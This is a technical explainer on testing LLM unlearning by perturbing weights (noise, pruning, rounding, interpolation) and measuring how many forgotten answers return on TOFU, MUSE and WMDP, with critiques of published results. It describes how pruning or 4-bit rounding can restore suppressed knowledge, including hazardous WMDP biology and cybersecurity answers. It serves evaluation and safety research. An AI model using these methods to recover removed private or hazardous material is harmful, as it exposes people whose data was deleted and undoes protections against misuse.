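# Reviving unlearned answers by adding noise to a language model's weights, pruning them, or moving them back toward the original

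## What does it mean to disturb the weights of an unlearned model?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain material. For large language models, the motives are mostly legal or protective. A person may demand the removal of their data under a privacy law such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a publisher may object that a model reproduces its books, and a developer may want a model that cannot help anyone build a pathogen. The model could be retrained without the material, but Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, a benchmark for unlearning, judged this too costly to be practical, especially when deletion requests arrive often. Researchers therefore adjust the existing model's weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and determine its output.

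Altering an unlearned model's weights a little, with no further training, may bring back some of the suppressed answers. Whether they return, and how large a change it takes, is evidence of how much the unlearning removed.

### What unlearning changes

The forget set is the material to remove, and the retain set is the material on which the model should perform as well as before. The original model, with weights θ_0, is the model just before unlearning, and the unlearned model, with weights θ_u, is the model just after it. Unlearning changes the weights by δ = θ_u − θ_0, which is called the unlearning update. The retrained model, which was trained without the forget set, is the reference for real forgetting. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) define the goal of unlearning as behavior like that of the retrained model.

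Most unlearning methods minimize a sum of two losses, L_forget + λ·L_retain. The forget loss falls as the model gets worse at the forget set, the retain loss stays low as long as the model keeps its performance elsewhere, and λ sets the balance between them. In the usual versions, neither loss measures what the weights store. If a change to the weights makes an answer improbable, the forget loss falls by the same amount whether the change destroyed the stored link between question and answer or only kept that link from affecting the output.

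Unlearning is also commonly done with small changes to the weights. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the peak learning rate, which scales each training step, was no higher than 0.00001 on three unlearning benchmarks, compared with 0.0003 for the ordinary training of Llama 3 8B. Small steps and a penalty for damage to the retain set keep θ_u close to θ_0, which holds the answers.

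An unlearned model may reply "I don't know" to every question about a person. As Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *TOFU*, these replies don't show whether the information is still in the model's weights, where someone could extract it.

### The unlearning methods

The simplest method is gradient ascent, which is ordinary training run in reverse: each step makes the forget-set answers less probable. Used alone, it ruins the model. Zhang, Lin and colleagues traced the collapse to a push that does not weaken once an answer has become improbable, so that the weights keep drifting and the output turns to gibberish. Gradient difference (GradDiff) adds ordinary training on the retain set as a counterweight. Negative preference optimization (NPO), which Zhang, Lin and colleagues proposed, changes the push itself. Its loss, averaged over the forget set, is

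(2/β) · log(1 + (π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))^β)

where π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the current model gives to answer y after question x, π_ref(y|x) is the same probability under the original model, and β is a positive constant. As the ratio falls toward zero the loss flattens, and answers that are already improbable stop driving the weights.

*Simplicity Prevails* (2024) argues that comparing the model with the original introduces a bias that limits unlearning. Its method, SimNPO, drops that comparison and uses the answer's average log-probability per token. SatImp, short for saturation and importance, also lowers the probability of forget-set answers, but it weights each token in the loss by how much suppression the token still needs and how much it matters to the answer.

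IdkDPO and UNDIAL instead give the model a substitute to learn. IdkDPO trains the model to favor a refusal such as "I don't know" over the true answer, using direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard technique for training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. *UNDIAL* (2024) takes the model's own predictions, subtracts a fixed amount from the score of each token to be forgotten, and trains the model to match the adjusted predictions.

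In representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), described in *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) train the model so that hazardous text drives the activations at one layer (the intermediate values it passes on) toward a fixed random vector, while harmless text leaves them unchanged. Later layers then have trouble processing the altered activations. Because the training updates only three layers, Li and colleagues allowed that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". As evidence against this, they found that linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read the correct answer from the activations, did only slightly better than chance.

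### The benchmarks

TOFU consists of 4,000 question-answer pairs, 20 for each of 200 invented authors. GPT-4 wrote the biographies, so a model contains their facts only if someone has fine-tuned it on this data. Experimenters first fine-tune a model on all the authors to get the original model, then try to unlearn 2, 10 or 20 of them. Producing a retrained model takes only a second fine-tuning run, on the remaining authors. Maini and colleagues measure the probability of the right answer and also compare it with the probabilities of several wrong answers in the same format. The comparison is meant to catch models that no longer produce the right answer but still give it a higher probability than the wrong ones.

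MUSE uses real text: BBC news articles published after August 2023 (News) and the Harry Potter novels (Books), with pages from a fan wiki as the retain set for Books. One of its scores measures verbatim memorization by giving the model the opening of a passage and checking how much its continuation overlaps with the true one. Another does the same for answers to questions about the content. An unlearned model should score about the same as the retrained model on both, so a score of 0.0 is too low. On Books, Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured 14.3 out of 100 for the retrained model on verbatim memorization and 28.9 on the questions, compared with 99.8 and 59.4 for the original model.

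WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) tests hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry with four-choice questions, so guessing scores about 25%. The conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 questions, and a preprint version has 4,157. Unlearning with RMU lowered the open model Zephyr-7B's score from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biosecurity questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on the cybersecurity ones, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell from 58.1% to 57.1%. The hazardous knowledge comes from the model's original training, with no added fine-tuning. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, prefer WMDP partly because they found that the fine-tuning required by TOFU and MUSE already damages a model's general abilities. But producing a true retrained model would require repeating all of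 pretraining without the hazardous text, so the chance score usually has to serve as the reference.

### The precedent: rounding the weights

Quantization rounds a model's weights to a coarser grid, and is routinely used to fit models onto smaller machines. Zhang, Wang and colleagues applied it to models that had just gone through unlearning on MUSE. Their main example is gradient ascent on Books, with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on the retain set. Rounding to 4 bits raised the retained knowledge from about 13% to about 89%. On verbatim memorization, the original model scored 99.8 before rounding and 85.3 after, while the unlearned model scored 13.0 before and 75.6 after. The 89% is relative to the rounded original; relative to the unrounded original, it would be 76%. (Another table in the paper puts the unlearned model at 23.8 before rounding, which would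 make the jump somewhat smaller.) Across all the methods that protected the retain set, 4-bit rounding raised the average from 21% to 83%, whereas 8-bit rounding changed little. The researchers attribute this to the spacing of the grid. If the largest weight is 200, the points of a 4-bit grid lie 25 apart and every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes zero, while the points of an 8-bit grid lie about 1.6 apart. An update much smaller than the spacing mostly disappears in the rounding. The original and unlearned models then land on nearly the same grid points, and because the original still gives most of the answers after rounding, the unlearned model does too.

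Another group, Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), also saw forget-set scores rise in *Downgrade to Upgrade* when they applied 4-bit rounding to models unlearned with NPO on both MUSE corpora. The rise was smaller when the unlearning had used a cruder optimizer that keeps only the sign of each gradient, so how δ comes about also matters.

Rounding is a poor way to find out why the answers return, though, because it comes in only a few fixed strengths. Rounding to eight bits had little effect and rounding to four bits had a large one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues left out two bits because models at that precision perform too badly, which leaves too few points to show much about how the effect changes with strength. Worse, rounding shifts the weights and erases δ, the small difference between θ_u and θ_0, at the same time. When answers return, one cannot tell whether any small shift would undo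 the forgetting or only a shift that cancels δ. To separate these possibilities, an experimenter needs disturbances of adjustable strength, some aimed at δ and some not.

### Noise, pruning and interpolation

The strength of a disturbance is its dose. For random noise, the disturbed weights are

θ_u + ε, with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I)

Each weight receives its own random number from a bell curve centered on zero, and the dose is the curve's standard deviation, σ. The identity matrix I means that the draws are independent of each other and have the same standard deviation. The draws also don't depend on δ.

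Pruning gives

M ⊙ θ_u

where M is a list of zeros and ones as long as the list of weights, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists position by position. A one keeps a weight and a zero deletes it. In magnitude pruning the zeros fall on the weights with the smallest absolute values, and the dose is the share s of weights that become zero. The choice depends on the size of a weight in θ_u and not on how far unlearning moved it.

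Interpolation gives

θ_u + α(θ_0 − θ_u)

which is the same as θ_0 + (1 − α)δ. The dose α is the fraction of the way back to the original model. At α = 0 the model is the unlearned one, at α = 1 it is the original, and at α = 0.5 every weight has lost half of its update. Interpolation is the only one of the three that aims at δ directly.

Rounding, noise, pruning and interpolation each affect an unlearning update differently. Suppose unlearning moved a weight from 0.0200 to 0.0203 (invented numbers). Rounding to the nearest multiple of 0.005 gives 0.0200 in both models, which erases the update. Noise with σ = 0.001 might turn 0.0203 into 0.0191 or 0.0214, a shift about four times as large as the update and equally likely to go in either direction. Pruning leaves the weight at 0.0203 or sets it to zero, depending on how many other weights are smaller. Interpolation at α = 0.5 gives 0.02015,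 which undoes half the update.

The disturbances also differ in who can carry them out. Noise and pruning need only θ_u, so anyone who has downloaded an unlearned model can apply them, and someone may prune a model just to make it smaller, without thinking about the forget set. Fan and colleagues list pruning, along with quantization and light fine-tuning, among the attacks on weights that can restore forgotten content. A customer who can use the model only through a company's interface can't do any of this. Interpolation also requires θ_0, which the developer has and which anyone can get if the original model was public before the unlearning, as Zephyr-7B was. But anyone who has θ_0 can get the answer from the original model directly, so interpolation is more useful as a measurement than as an attack.

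The type of disturbance also affects what a returned answer proves. Random noise contains no information about the forget set, and neither does a pruning mask computed from θ_u alone. If either brings back correct answers more often than guessing would, the information must still have been in θ_u. Relearning fine-tunes the unlearned model and checks what returns beyond the fine-tuning material. This gives less clear evidence, because the fine-tuning may teach part of what it appears to uncover. Interpolation mixes in the weights of a model that still has the answers, so they return by construction at α = 1. The informative measure is therefore the smallest α that closes a given share of the gap between the unlearned and original scores. This share is called the recovery fraction.

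## How is a recovery curve measured and read?

A recovery curve plots a model's score on the forget set against the dose of a disturbance. The experimenter first chooses a score, such as the average probability the model gives to the correct answers, and records it for three undisturbed models. The unlearned model's score is the starting point, the original model's score marks full recovery, and the retrained model's score is the level to expect from a model that never saw the material. The experimenter then disturbs a fresh copy of the unlearned model at each dose in a series and measures its forget-set score and utility.

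The recovery fraction at a given dose is

R(dose) = (m(dose) − m(0)) / (m_original − m(0))

where m(dose) is the disturbed unlearned model's score, m(0) is its score before the disturbance, and m_original is the original model's score. R is 0 if nothing has returned and 1 if the score is back at the original level. It is negative if the disturbance pushes the score further away from that level. The half-recovery dose is the smallest dose at which R reaches 0.5. Some curves never get that far and have no half-recovery dose.

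Here is a sweep with invented numbers. The disturbance is random noise, and the dose is σ divided by the typical change that unlearning made to a weight. The scores are probabilities of the correct answer.

| Dose | Unlearned model | R | Utility of unlearned model | Retrained model | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.89 |
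| 1 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.41 |

The gap between the unlearned and the original model is 0.80. At dose 2 the unlearned model has gained 0.48, so R is 0.48/0.80 = 0.60. A straight line between the points at doses 1 and 2 reaches R = 0.5 at a dose of about 1.7, which is the half-recovery dose.

At dose 4 the model has lost about half its utility. A low forget-set score there is weak evidence of forgetting, because a badly damaged model may be unable to produce answers that its weights still contain. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), a common framework for running and scoring unlearning experiments, excluded models from its stress tests if their utility had dropped by more than 20%, since nobody would use them. The same rule would remove dose 4 from this curve.

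Utility can also rise with the dose. In *reversing unlearning with compression techniques*, an unreviewed post on the forum LessWrong, GradDiff reduced a model's utility to 0.465, compared with 0.648 for a reference model. Pruning 20% of the weights raised utility to 0.637 and restored nearly all of the suppressed knowledge. A developer who checked only utility would have concluded that pruning had improved the model.

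Noise needs several random draws at each dose, because a single draw may recover unusually many answers by chance. Magnitude pruning and interpolation produce the same weights every time, so repeats require rerunning the unlearning with different random seeds. The choice of questions adds uncertainty too. The 400 questions in TOFU's largest standard forget set concern only 20 authors, and a model that recovers one fact about an author may well recover others. An error margin that treats the questions as independent will therefore probably be too narrow. Resampling whole authors rather than individual questions avoids this problem.

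### Controls

A disturbance can raise a score without bringing back any memory. For example, if noise spreads a model's probability more evenly over the possible answers, the correct answers gain probability even if the model never learned them. To detect this, the experimenter applies the same disturbance to the retrained model, which never learned the answers, so a rise there can't be recovered memory. The experimenter also disturbs the original model to estimate the highest score an unlearned model could reach under the same disturbance. If noise lowers the original model's score from 0.90 to 0.74, that ceiling is closer to 0.74 than to 0.90.

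A fraction that includes both controls is

(m_unlearned(dose) − m_retrained(dose)) / (m_original(dose) − m_retrained(dose))

with all three models at the same dose. In the invented sweep it comes to 0.38/0.54, or 0.70, at dose 2, somewhat more than the uncontrolled 0.60. But if the retrained model had risen to 0.50 instead of 0.20, it would be 0.08/0.24, or 0.33. Most of the unlearned model's gain would then have nothing to do with the forget set.

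The controls also matter in real data. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* tests 4-bit versions of the original, retrained and unlearned models. On questions about the Harry Potter books, rounding to 4 bits raised the score of the model unlearned with gradient ascent and a retain-set penalty from 15.1 to 34.6. It lowered the original model's score from 59.4 to 36.8 and the retrained model's from 28.9 to 24.1. The uncontrolled recovery fraction is 44%, which looks like a partial return. It rises to 90% with the rounded original as the ceiling, and is 83% with the rounded retrained model as the floor as well. The 83% figure also doesn't depend on the unlearned model's score before rounding, which another table in the paper gives as 25.1. Starting from that score, the uncontrolled fraction would be only 28%.

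On the news articles, rounding raised the retrained model's score from 33.1 to 36.0, even though that model was trained without those articles. A gain of about three points in an unlearned model would not be evidence that it remembers them. The model unlearned by the same method gained far more, from 27.1 to 50.9, so in this case the gain is still evidence of memory.

Many experiments lack these controls. Dorna and colleagues compare the unlearned model with the retrained one when they test relearning, but their formula for quantization uses only the unlearned model's scores before and after quantization. *Sparsity-Aware Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026), the main source of pruning results, includes the original and retrained models only in unpruned form.

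Interpolation needs a different control, because moving the retrained model toward θ_0 would give it weights that contain the answers, and a rise in its score could reflect that knowledge. One can instead move the unlearned model equally far in a random direction. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) used this kind of control in an experiment that added a fixed vector to the model's activations (its intermediate values) to bring answers back. Random vectors of the same length also raised the forget-set scores a little, but by much less than the fixed vector did, and less consistently. This small gain is a reason to run the control, because a large enough push in any direction may partly weaken the unlearning.

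### Which score, and which way it points

Experimenters measure the probability of a correct answer with teacher forcing. They give the model the question and the answer text, and record the probability of each answer token given the true tokens before it. This detects small changes long before the model would produce the answer unaided. But the probability can be high even when the model doesn't know the answer, because the model sees the earlier part of the answer and much of a typical answer is predictable wording.

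In another example with invented numbers, an answer has ten tokens, two for a name and eight for stock phrasing. The model gives each name token a probability of 0.01 and each of the others 0.50. The geometric mean, a common way to average token probabilities, is 0.23. If a disturbance raises the eight stock tokens to 0.95 and leaves the name tokens unchanged, the score rises to 0.38, although the name is no more likely than before. For this reason, *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) applies teacher forcing but scores only the words that carry the fact, such as a person's name or a book title.

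The recovery fraction R also depends on the probability scale, so it means little unless the scale is stated. If the probability rises from 0.01 to 0.10 and the original model gives 0.90, R is 0.10 on a linear scale. On a logarithmic scale R is 0.51, because a tenfold increase is about half of the way from 0.01 to 0.90. The linear figure is closer to what a user would notice, while the logarithmic figure is more sensitive to traces that an attacker could build on.

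In free generation, the model writes its own answer and the experimenter compares it with the true one, usually with ROUGE, a measure of how much two texts overlap. This comes closest to what a user would see. Stock phrasing inflates this score too, and damage to the model's writing can lower it regardless of what the model knows. The original quantization test in *OpenUnlearning* penalized a score only if it rose after rounding, so a drop caused by clumsy writing counted as stability. Lee and colleagues replaced that test's formula with one that penalizes both rises and drops.

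The choice between the two scores may decide whether an experiment finds recovery. Dorna and colleagues rated each score by the ratio of its value before 4-bit rounding to its value after, capped at 1. Probability got 0.60 and ROUGE got 0.93, so probability rose much more in relative terms. The absolute rise could still be small, since a rise from 0.006 to 0.010 also gives a ratio of 0.60. Lee and colleagues, using their own formula and 150 unlearned models, got nearly equal ratings of 0.92 for probability and 0.93 for ROUGE.

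Random guessing gives an accuracy of about 25% on multiple-choice questions with four options, which sets the floor for the score. On 1,000 questions, a score from guessing will typically be within about 1.4 points of that. If we assume that a model answers each question either correctly without guessing or by guessing at random, the share it answers without guessing is (accuracy − 0.25)/0.75. An accuracy of 35% then corresponds to about 13% answered without guessing. This correction doesn't change the recovery fraction, because the 0.25 cancels when one score is subtracted from another, and dividing by 0.75 scales the numerator and denominator equally. But multiple-choice accuracy measures recognition, and a model may pick the right option without being able to write the answer down.

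Composite scores are the easiest to misread. The Memorization Score in *OpenUnlearning* combines four measures:

- Extraction strength is high if the model can complete an answer after seeing only a little of it.
- Exact memorization is the share of answer tokens that the model predicts correctly.
- Paraphrased probability is the probability of a reworded correct answer.
- The truth ratio is the probability of the correct answer divided by the combined probability of the correct answer and a similar wrong one.

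Dorna and colleagues subtract each of them from 1 and take the harmonic mean, a kind of average that a single low value pulls down sharply. A higher Memorization Score therefore means the model remembers less. The direction of the truth ratio also depends on which version is used. In the version Maini and colleagues used, as Dorna and colleagues describe it, the value is highest when the model has no preference between the right and the wrong answer, so it falls as knowledge of the right answer returns.

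Wang and colleagues combine the Memorization Score and utility into one aggregate by taking their harmonic mean. When they pruned half the weights of two models that had unlearned 10% of TOFU, both aggregates fell by about the same amount, from 0.58 to 0.48 for GradDiff and from 0.57 to 0.45 for NPO. But the Memorization Scores moved in opposite directions. GradDiff's fell from 0.58 to 0.42 while its utility barely moved (0.57 to 0.56), as one would expect if answers were returning. NPO's rose from 0.74 to 0.79 while its utility fell from 0.47 to 0.31, so the model had become worse at everything, including the forget set. In the same table, the original model scores 0.06 and the retrained model 0.72, which contradicts Wang and colleagues' reading of the rise to 0.79 as a sign of retained knowledge. The recovery fraction for the Memorization Score is 31% for GradDiff and −7% for NPO.

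The anchors also have to come from the same experiment. In Dorna and colleagues' comparison of methods on TOFU, which used a smaller Llama model, the retrained model's Memorization Score was 0.31. A score of 0.5 would mean too much forgetting in that comparison but too little in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

| Score | If answers return | What else can move it |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | Rises | Stock phrasing becoming more or less predictable |
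| Overlap in free generation | Rises | Damaged writing lowers it |
| Four-choice accuracy | Rises above about 25% | Luck, when the model is guessing |
| Memorization Score | Falls | General damage raises it |
| Aggregate of Memorization Score and utility | Usually falls | A loss of utility lowers it |

### Comparing doses across disturbances

A noise level of σ = 0.00005, a pruned share of 20% and an interpolation fraction of 0.3 have no common unit, but the weight changes they produce can be compared by relative size and direction. If a disturbance changes θ_u by Δ, its relative size is ‖Δ‖/‖δ‖, where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Its direction is the cosine between Δ and −δ, which is 1 if the disturbance points straight back to the original model, 0 if it is perpendicular to the unlearning update, and −1 if it pushes further in the direction of unlearning. Multiplying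 the two gives the share of δ that the disturbance cancels.

For interpolation, the relative size is α and the cosine is 1, so the share canceled is α. For random noise in a model with a billion weights, the cosine with −δ is typically about 0.00003 in magnitude, so even noise ten times as long as δ cancels or adds only about 0.03% of it. If answers come back under such noise, the noise can't have revived them by undoing the update. The forgetting must have depended on a precise arrangement of weights that any sufficiently large change would upset.

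Pruning could fall anywhere between adding random noise and interpolating toward the original weights. Suppose, using invented values, that it changes the weights by 20 times the length of the unlearning update δ, at a cosine of 0.02 with the direction back to the original. It then cancels 40% of the update and also makes a change about 20 times as long as δ in unrelated directions. Either part could cause a recovery. To tell which one did, the experimenter can add random noise of the same length in one test and interpolate to α = 0.4 in another.

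The same σ can also be large relative to one unlearning method's update and small relative to another's. According to *reversing unlearning with compression techniques*, the average normalized change per weight was 0.000049 to 0.000057 for SimNPO, depending on the type of layer, but only 0.000013 to 0.000017 for RMU. If these figures are read as typical changes to a weight, noise with σ = 0.00005 is about as large as SimNPO's update and three to four times as large as RMU's. If RMU's forgetting appears more fragile at that σ, this difference alone could be the reason. Averages over the whole model can also mislead. When RMU updates only three layers, noise added to every layer falls mostly on weights that unlearning didn't change, so the noise has to be compared with the update layer by layer.

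Length is still an imperfect basis for comparison, because equally long changes can damage the model by very different amounts. Plotting R against the loss of utility also shows how much recovery each disturbance brings for the same loss.

### Four shapes

In a **flat** curve, R stays near zero at every dose. The knowledge may be gone, but the doses may also have been too small compared with δ, or the disturbance may have damaged the model before it could restore any answers. Utility partly distinguishes these cases. If utility never changed, the sweep should include larger doses, and if it collapsed early, the disturbance was too crude for this test. Even when the curve is flat under noise, another disturbance could still recover the answers fully.

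When the average climbs steadily, every answer may be gaining a little probability, or a growing number of answers may be returning all at once, each at a different dose. Only curves for individual questions can show which. The difference matters to a person whose data the model was supposed to forget, because in the second case some facts are fully exposed at a dose where the average still looks low.

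A **sudden** jump within a narrow range of doses may mean that a barrier has given way, but it can also come from how recovery is measured. In free generation, the model typically writes the highest-scoring token, so the text doesn't change until the right token overtakes its rival. Measuring probability reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Probability is an S-shaped (sigmoid) function of the difference between token scores, so a steady shift in the weights can still produce a steep rise. If the jump disappears when log-probability is plotted instead, the weights probably contain no threshold.

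A **peaked** curve rises and then falls, as in the invented sweep. A natural reading is that a moderate dose disrupts the forgetting and a larger one damages the whole model, which the controls can test. The fraction with both controls is 0.70 at dose 2 and also 0.70 (0.16/0.23) at dose 4. So the unlearned model's fall after the peak is no larger than the original model's decline would predict, and the model has not forgotten the answers again. The denominator is small at dose 4, though, so a slight measurement error would change the fraction a lot.

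A coarse sweep can easily miss a peak. Testing only doses 0, 1 and 4 would have given recovery fractions of 0.25 and 0.30 at the two nonzero doses, suggesting that recovery was modest and nearly level. In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, recovery had a narrow peak of this kind when about a fifth of the weights were pruned. A second, finer sweep around any dose where R or utility changes quickly can find such peaks.

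Testing more doses brings the opposite risk, because the highest of many noisy results is biased upward. If the true recovery is zero at ten doses and each measurement has an independent random error of 0.05, the highest of the ten will average about 0.08. Also searching over several unlearning methods and scores makes the bias larger. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* deliberately reports the maximum over all strengths, as the worst-case leakage to an attacker who has tuned the strength perfectly. That is a reasonable bound for a security audit, but an attacker who doesn't know the answers can't directly measure which strength is best. For an unbiased estimate, the experimenter can find the peak dose on half of the forgotten authors and report R at that dose for the other half.

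## Does pruning small weights bring unlearned answers back?

Recovery in pruning tests on unlearned language models has ranged from almost complete to none. Two of the tests are unreviewed student projects from courses at BlueDot Impact, an organization that teaches AI safety. One, the 8B project, pruned a model with eight billion weights, and the other, the 1B project, pruned a model with one billion. Most of the remaining measurements come from Wang and colleagues, who pruned half the weights of several models. Two more papers include pruning tests in studies of how attackers can extract what unlearned models are supposed to have lost.

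### Almost complete recovery in an 8B model

The 8B project unlearned 10% of TOFU's invented authors from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, making one model with each of GradDiff, SimNPO and RMU. It then set the smallest 10%, 20% or 30% of the weights to zero. A single cutoff applied to all the linear layers, which hold most of a language model's weights, so layers with many small weights lost more than others. The score is the teacher-forced probability of the correct answer, which was 0.992 for the original model and 0.104 for the retrained one. The table also gives the recovery fraction, R.

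| Share pruned | GradDiff | R | SimNPO | R | RMU | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.028 | 0 | 0.088 | 0 | 0.067 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.187 | 0.16 | 0.112 | 0.03 | 0.124 | 0.06 |
| 20% | 0.979 | 0.99 | 0.333 | 0.27 | 0.963 | 0.97 |
| 30% | 0.938 | 0.94 | 0.935 | 0.94 | 0.940 | 0.94 |

Linear interpolation between these points gives a half-recovery dose of about 14% of the weights for GradDiff, 15% for RMU and 23% for SimNPO. Pruning 20% of the weights restored more than 4-bit rounding did in all three models. Rounding gave an R of 0.67 for GradDiff, 0.63 for RMU and 0.13 for SimNPO.

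Predictable wording can't account for scores this high. In the earlier example of a ten-token answer that includes a two-token name, a score of 0.979 would require a probability of about 0.90 for each name token, even if the model gave the other eight a probability of 1. A model that was not trained on the invented biographies could not predict names that well. The lack of a control in which the retrained model is pruned therefore matters little. To explain the result, pruning would have to raise that model's score from 0.104 to above 0.9 without any source for the facts.

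A pruned original model would have been a more useful comparison. The three methods suppress answers in different ways and started from different scores, yet at 30% pruning all three models scored within 0.005 of each other. We would expect this if pruning had removed the whole effect of unlearning and the remaining shortfall from 0.992 were damage that the original would also suffer. If the original also dropped to about 0.94 at 30% pruning, all three models would have fully recovered at that level.

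These are single runs from the author's first research project. The write-up gives the wrong size for TOFU, listing 450 authors instead of 200 and 900 questions in the 10% forget set instead of 400. It also includes an automated rejection notice from LessWrong, citing a rule against text that a language model wrote or edited. None of this bears directly on the measured probabilities, but the write-up may contain other errors. The author reports that utility held up at every pruning level, but gives a figure only for GradDiff at 20%, where utility rose. According to the post, the code, detailed results and trained models are on GitHub, so another researcher could check the numbers and add the missing controls with little effort.

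### Partial recovery in a 1B model

The 1B project used the same score and the same share of TOFU, but with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and ready-made unlearned models from the OpenUnlearning collection. The original model scored 0.881 and the retrained one 0.116. The author dropped GradDiff because it barely forgot anything, and RMU because it either failed to forget or became incoherent. That left NPO, SimNPO and IdkDPO.

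The NPO model recovered most when the author pruned 20% of its weights. R reached 42%, equivalent to a score of about 0.49, up from 0.209. Rounding to 4 bits had raised the score to 0.353, about half as large a gain. The author first tested pruning 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of the weights, saw the most recovery at 10%, and found the peak only after adding tests at 15% and 20%.

The SimNPO and IdkDPO models recovered at most 3% at the doses that left them working, which is below the retrained model's score. Only two doses, 10% and 30%, support this finding, because pruning half the weights or more destroyed the utility of all three models and the author ran the two extra doses only on NPO. These two doses could have missed a peak at 20% like NPO's.

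NPO started at 0.209, well above the retrained model's 0.116, so its unlearning was incomplete, although the paper says all three methods began at or below the retrained model's level. The higher start also left NPO less distance to recover, not more as the paper suggests. Its gap to the original was 0.67, compared with 0.81 for SimNPO and 0.86 for IdkDPO. More seriously, a small change to the weights may be enough to bring back a half-suppressed answer. The 42% peak would then be weak evidence about models in which unlearning had gone far enough.

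The NPO model also generated free-form answers to 20 questions before compression, after 4-bit rounding and after 20% pruning. None of the three versions reproduced the exact names, book titles or awards. This is consistent with the rise in probability, because the ten-token answer would score 0.49 if the stock tokens each had a probability of 0.95 and the name tokens only 0.035. The sample is also small. If pruning had brought back one answer in ten, a random sample of 20 questions would still miss all of them about 12% of the time.

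The author also compressed the model by replacing each weight matrix with an approximation that kept 99% of its components (a truncated singular value decomposition). This halved the model's utility. The recovery fraction was −26%, but such damage can hide a recovery.

### Half the weights pruned

Wang and colleagues tested four unlearning methods at 50% sparsity, which means half the weights were set to zero. On TOFU, they compared magnitude pruning with Wanda and SparseGPT, which use sample text to decide which weights to delete. Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its inputs, so a small weight with large inputs can survive. SparseGPT also adjusts the surviving weights to compensate for the deleted ones.

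The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B on the 10% forget set. The recovery fractions use the Memorization Score, which falls when answers return (the original model scores 0.06).

| Method | Memorization Score, unpruned | Utility, unpruned | Magnitude: R (utility) | SparseGPT: R (utility) | Wanda: R (utility) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.58 | 0.57 | 31% (0.56) | 8% (0.48) | 6% (0.46) |
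| NPO | 0.74 | 0.47 | −7% (0.31) | −3% (0.37) | −3% (0.38) |
| UNDIAL | 0.52 | 0.76 | −39% (0.28) | 15% (0.71) | 17% (0.71) |
| SatImp | 0.63 | 0.62 | −5% (0.37) | −4% (0.58) | −2% (0.60) |

Pruning lowers the aggregate score of all these methods, and Wang and colleagues conclude that it degrades them all. But the recovery fractions for NPO and SatImp are negative under all three techniques, so the aggregate scores of these two methods fell only because utility fell. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues again misread NPO's higher Memorization Score as retained knowledge. They treat lower scores as better forgetting, although the tables mark higher scores as better.

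With UNDIAL, the result depended heavily on the pruning technique. Magnitude pruning wrecked the model, and its forget-set answers disappeared along with everything else. Wanda and SparseGPT left utility at 0.71 and closed about a sixth of the gap. With GradDiff, magnitude pruning produced the largest recovery.

The paper also reports results for forget sets of 1% and 5%. Across the three forget-set sizes, four methods and three pruning techniques, the Memorization Score moved toward the original model in 16 of 36 cases, away from it in 19, and stayed the same in one. The largest recovery was 37%, for GradDiff on the 5% set with magnitude pruning. The only NPO case that suggests recovery, with Wanda on the 1% set, has the same three scores as an UNDIAL case on that set, so it may be a copying error.

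Wang and colleagues give one example of an answer that returned in the model's own words. They asked for the full name of the author born in Baghdad on June 4, 1934. The unlearned 8B model gave a wrong name before pruning and the right one after. They don't say how many other answers came back or stayed forgotten, so the example shows only that pruning can bring an answer back.

#### Hazardous knowledge, news and novels

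The results on WMDP and MUSE look quite different. Wang and colleagues used only magnitude pruning, again at 50%, on Zephyr-7B for WMDP and on two other 7B models for MUSE. Each cell shows the scores before and after pruning.

| Score | GradDiff | NPO | UNDIAL | SatImp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology (forget) | 0.25 → 0.35 | 0.27 → 0.35 | 0.35 → 0.45 | 0.26 → 0.33 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.43 → 0.35 | 0.44 → 0.38 | 0.48 → 0.40 | 0.54 → 0.47 |
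| News questions, forget set | 0.35 → 0.47 | 0.33 → 0.42 | 0.30 → 0.40 | 0.33 → 0.38 |
| News questions, retain set | 0.46 → 0.35 | 0.47 → 0.40 | 0.53 → 0.44 | 0.49 → 0.41 |
| Books questions, forget set | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.31 → 0.38 | 0.24 → 0.32 | 0.07 → 0.24 |
| Books questions, retain set | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.60 → 0.51 | 0.52 → 0.44 | 0.37 → 0.31 |

After pruning, every model except GradDiff on Books got better at the forget set and worse at everything else. Damage alone would lower both scores, and it would push accuracy on the four-choice WMDP questions toward 0.25. Biology accuracy on WMDP instead rose by 7 to 10 points, which is far too much to be luck with over a thousand questions. Cybersecurity accuracy rose by 6 to 9 points. The recovery fractions are between 16% and 41%, and they would be higher if measured against a pruned original, which would surely score below the unpruned one.

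The smallest gain, SatImp's 5 points on the News questions, is the least certain because it is not much more than the 3 points that 4-bit rounding had added to a retrained model. GradDiff's result on Books is uninformative because unlearning had destroyed the model. It scored zero on both sets of questions before pruning, and pruning did not repair it.

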